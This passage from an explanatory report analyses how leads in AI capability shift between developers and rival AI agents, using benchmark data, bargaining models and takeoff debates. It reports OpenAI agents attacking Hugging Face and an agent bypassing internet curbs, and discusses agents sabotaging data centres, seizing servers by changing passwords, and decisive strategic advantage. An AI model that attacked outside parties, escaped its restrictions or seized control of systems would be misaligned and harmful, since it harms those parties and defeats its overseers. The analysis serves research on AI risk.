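| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 3.4 points |

The lead moved to another company only twice in this period, when Google took it in November and OpenAI took it back in December. In the other four cases, a new OpenAI model replaced an older one. Even the largest gain is well within the uncertainty of the scores, since the interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 158 to 170. Epoch AI notes that several leads would last somewhat longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

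The lead may have changed again in June 2026, depending on which edition of Epoch AI's index is used. When Claude Fable 5 came out, the news site ProPakistani reported that the model had taken first place by 161 points to 160. In a later edition, GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead again, by 161.3 to 161.0. Neither model had changed, but Epoch AI recalculates old scores as it adds benchmarks and models.

Larger steps came in late 2024, with the first reasoning models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led that summer, and Epoch AI scores it at 130 points. OpenAI's o1 must have scored at least 141.8 in December, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet got that score two months later and didn't take the lead. The frontier therefore rose by about 12 points in two steps, o1-mini and o1. Epoch AI says a difference of 8 points is similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* also finds that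 the lead now changes faster but by smaller amounts than it did with GPT-4 or the first reasoning models.

The lead can change often even when rivals improve at the same rate. Suppose two developers each improve by 15 points a year and release a model every four months, with their releases two months apart. Each release then adds 5 points, and whoever released last leads by 2.5, so the lead changes every two months. Rivals that understand this could bargain based on their average strengths, but each would still be tempted to fight just after its own release, when its advantage is greatest.

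#### Jumps on single benchmarks

Scores on a single benchmark can change much more abruptly than the index. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI model can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the highest score by a leading model was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% on 24 July and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on 3 September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The best score doubled in six weeks, whereas the highest ECI score normally rises by less than two points in that time.

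Relative strength can change suddenly partly because benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve as capability rises. If a benchmark has a steepness of 0.5 per ECI point, a model 4 points below its difficulty scores 12%, and one 4 points above it scores 88%. Half a year of steady progress can therefore raise scores from 12% to 88%.

The software around a model can matter just as much. The same day GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, it scored 99.9% with a scaffold that used OpenAI's features for managing long contexts. Two agents with identical weights could therefore score very differently on such puzzles if only one had the better scaffold.

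How suddenly relative strength changes between rivals depends on whether their contest behaves more like the broad index or like one steep benchmark. In a contest with Elo ratings, an agent's chance of winning falls from 50% to 42% if its rival pulls ahead by about 58 points, and to 17% if the rival pulls ahead by about 280. Nobody has measured how many ECI points would produce either change in a direct conflict between agents. If the conflict depends on one skill, such as finding a particular flaw in a program, a modest general advance could be enough to shift the odds sharply.

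### What could cause a sudden shift

The table gives rough sizes for six causes. Most are arithmetic on figures from earlier sections, with progress measured at its recent pace.

| Cause | Possible size | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| New method | Up to ten months of progress, judging by the first reasoning models | On release, though the work behind it takes longer |
| Release of a model held back for four months | Four months of progress | One day |
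| Theft of the leader's weights | The follower's whole lag, often four to eight months | Days, if the thief has the chips |
| Loss of a third of one's chips | A third of running copies, then a month or two of extra lag | Copies at once, lag over later training runs |
| Two-week pause in all research | About two weeks of progress | Two weeks |
| Five times as many tokens | About ten months of progress on cyber tasks | Minutes |

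#### New methods

A new method can give one developer a large advantage, but turning the method into a finished model usually takes months. The 12 points gained in late 2024 overstate what reasoning alone contributed, because they also include the effects of more compute and better data. DeepSeek's R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview, which gives some idea of how long such an advantage can last against a capable follower.

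Rivals experience the change in relative strength on the day an agent starts using a new model. If they haven't seen the research behind it, even a gradual advance inside the company that developed it will look sudden to them.

#### Models that developers hold back

Strength can appear to shift suddenly when people learn of a change that has already happened. METR's work at Anthropic, described earlier, showed that unreleased models can be well ahead of public ones. Even specialists had misjudged the pace. thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times the old pace this year. METR estimated about twice the old pace.

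A hidden lead can cause a fight even if neither side's strength is about to change. Suppose an agent can make its rival only one offer on how to split a resource worth 1, and fighting would destroy a fifth of it. The agent thinks the rival is equally likely to have a 50% chance of winning or, thanks to a secret model, an 80% chance. Offering 0.64 would satisfy the rival in either case and leave the agent with 0.36. Offering 0.40 would satisfy only the weaker version of the rival, but would leave the agent with 0.38 on average, including the cases where they fight. The agent therefore makes the lower offer and accepts a 50% chance of a fight.

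If the secret model gave the rival only a 70% chance, the generous offer would be better. The agent starts to gamble when that chance exceeds 75%. A rival with a secret model could avoid the fight by proving how strong it is, but it might lose its advantage by doing so. For example, if its strength depends on an unknown software flaw, showing the flaw lets the other side repair it.

Developers can also give a few users access to a model they withhold from the public. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws on its own, and that partner companies were already using it to fix flaws in their software. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly number before Mythos, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The timing suggests that AI was finding flaws in large numbers, though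 it doesn't show how many Mythos found. Partners could repair their software before attackers had a similar model, so early access changed their relative strength in both attack and defence.

#### Theft and lost chips

A rival that steals the leader's weights can close a gap in model quality at once. The leader might not notice the theft for some time and could go on bargaining as if it were still ahead.

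When an agent loses chips, the number of copies it can run falls immediately, which could be decisive in the middle of a conflict. The quality of its model falls behind only later, as its developer trains successors with less compute. Export controls mostly slow the improvement of future models, since existing chips keep running. A cloud provider that closes an account cuts the number of copies immediately, and an agent that rents all its compute from one provider could lose every copy at once.

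#### The pauses of 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks.

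These pauses probably shifted relative strength only a little. In Gan's simple model, a follower six months behind would gain about two weeks on a leader that stopped all research for two weeks, and neither company stopped everything. Two weeks would matter more between American companies, which are about two months apart. But OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their work that summer, so some of the effect cancelled out.

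OpenAI's pause in September was potentially more important. It covered training, evaluation and tool use for OpenAI's most capable models, with some exceptions, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Pausing training stops an agent from improving, but taking away its tools weakens it immediately, because an agent that can't browse, run code or send messages has little power to act against a rival, however good its model is.

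In Powell's account of civil wars, rebels may attack while a government is temporarily weak because the government can't credibly promise to keep its concessions once it recovers. A rival agent might likewise try to take what it can before a paused competitor returns to full strength.

A pause by the leader helps the follower only if the follower keeps working. In September, ChinaTalk hosted a discussion of whether Chinese developers would slow down too. One speaker, Nathan Lambert, argued that nobody can measure the frontier. If he is right, rivals that agree to slow down could each believe the other is gaining.

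#### Buying more inference compute

An agent can increase its inference compute within minutes if it has money and spare chips are available. In the Lyptus Research tests described earlier, giving GPT-5.3-Codex five times as many tokens improved its performance by more than the usual lead of closed models over open ones.

AI companies may already have a large advantage over their customers in the compute they use to run AIs. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster quoted by thezvi, loosely estimates that the companies run their AIs with about 10,000 times as much compute as the public does. Most of that compute goes to research rather than conflict, but a company could redirect some of it quickly.

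Several things limit how much an agent can gain on a rival by suddenly buying more tokens. Additional tokens help much less on tasks that the agent can already do or can't do at all. The rival can also buy more, and if both increase their budgets fivefold, their relative strength may hardly change. The provider also has records of large purchases, so two agents could agree to cap their spending and ask the provider to check that they comply.

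### Smooth or abrupt progress?

Forecasters have long disagreed about whether AI will become very capable smoothly or in a leap. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that progress will be smooth because somebody will build a slightly worse but already very useful AI before anyone builds one that can transform the economy. He thought many companies would be competing to improve it, so no single step should be enormous. He expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

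Eliezer Yudkowsky disputed this in an exchange with Christiano that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2021. He argued that smooth progress on one measure, such as how well a model predicts text, doesn't reveal when a new kind of ability will appear or how much it will matter. He also cited his argument from the evolution of human brains. Christiano replies that natural selection wasn't directed at producing technology, whereas AI developers deliberately look for useful abilities and would exploit early, weak versions of them.

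Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for predictions on which they differed, and found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano gave an AI about an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores. Both men had thought this unlikely, and the result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of only about two. It is also more relevant to how fast AI progressed in mathematics than to whether that progress came in a leap.

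*Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, covers 37 technological trends and identifies ten leaps that each equaled more than a century of progress at the previous rate. One came with the first nuclear weapons, which were thousands of times more powerful by weight than earlier explosives. Another came with the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which cut the time to send a message across the ocean from days to minutes.

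These examples show that huge leaps are possible, but not how common they are, because AI Impacts chose many of the trends after people had suggested that they might contain one. Leaps also seem less common in measures that many people are working hard to improve. Between 1984 and 2018, the rating of the best chess program never jumped by ten years' worth of progress at once. Its most notable jump, in 2008, was equal to about four years of progress, which would still matter a great deal to an opponent.

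The dispute is about the frontier, but relative strength can behave differently. A huge leap may leave relative strength unchanged if every agent can buy it on the same day. Relative strength can also shift suddenly while the frontier advances smoothly, if one agent gets upgrades every month and its rival gets them once a year. For bargains between rivals, how evenly access spreads matters at least as much as how smoothly the best model improves.

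### Could a lead of months be decisive?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as an advantage large enough for a project to achieve complete world domination. He compared the lag between projects with the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the transition takes days or weeks, the second project is probably too far behind to keep up. If it takes decades, several projects will probably develop side by side. If it takes months or years, either could happen.

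Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that one side could still gain a decisive advantage in a slow transition. Progress would still be much faster than today, so a one-year lead could be worth as much as a lead of decades is now. An army with technology decades ahead could probably defeat a much larger one.

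Gan's scenario illustrates how a gap in capability can grow while the lag in time stays the same. Its capability scale runs from 0, where AI automates the engineering of machine learning, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1 and covers the second half in the last three. The follower starts six months behind, a gap of 0.06. If it stayed exactly six months behind, Gan's equations would put it at only 0.29 when the leader reached 1, making the gap twelve times as large.

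One objection is that the lag should shrink as progress speeds up, because followers can use better AI to copy faster. As with self-improvement, this depends on whether they have access to nearly the same models as the leader. In Gan's full scenario, the follower also learns more as the gap widens, so it ends up closer than 0.29.

A second objection is that a lead in AI isn't the same as a lead in power. The United States had nuclear weapons for four years before the Soviet Union tested one, and didn't use them to take over the world. A country with an AI lead of months might be able to design better weapons but not build them in time, and its rivals could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Kokotajlo could answer that better AI might also speed up factories, find ways around defences or win people over, though no one can yet measure these effects.

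The belief that a lead will become decisive can be dangerous even if it is wrong. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. He wondered whether the country had a duty to start a war at the best moment. A follower that expects to lose all its bargaining power within a year has even more reason to act early, perhaps by sabotaging the leader's data centres.

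Smaller contests can be won with much smaller leads. If two agents are competing for control of one company's servers, the first to gain full access can change the passwords and lock the other out. A lead of hours might decide the contest permanently, even though the loser's model would soon have been as capable.

Gan also estimates how long two countries could keep an agreement to pause if a large enough lead would be decisive. Each must be able to respond before the other could complete a secret project. The leader's time to respond shrinks during the pause because computing power keeps growing. In Gan's example, deterring a secret project becomes too expensive after 18.9 months, when that time has fallen to about 6.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the start. These figures depend on Gan's assumptions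 about payoffs and costs, but they illustrate how a bargain can fail after a gradual shift that both sides foresaw.
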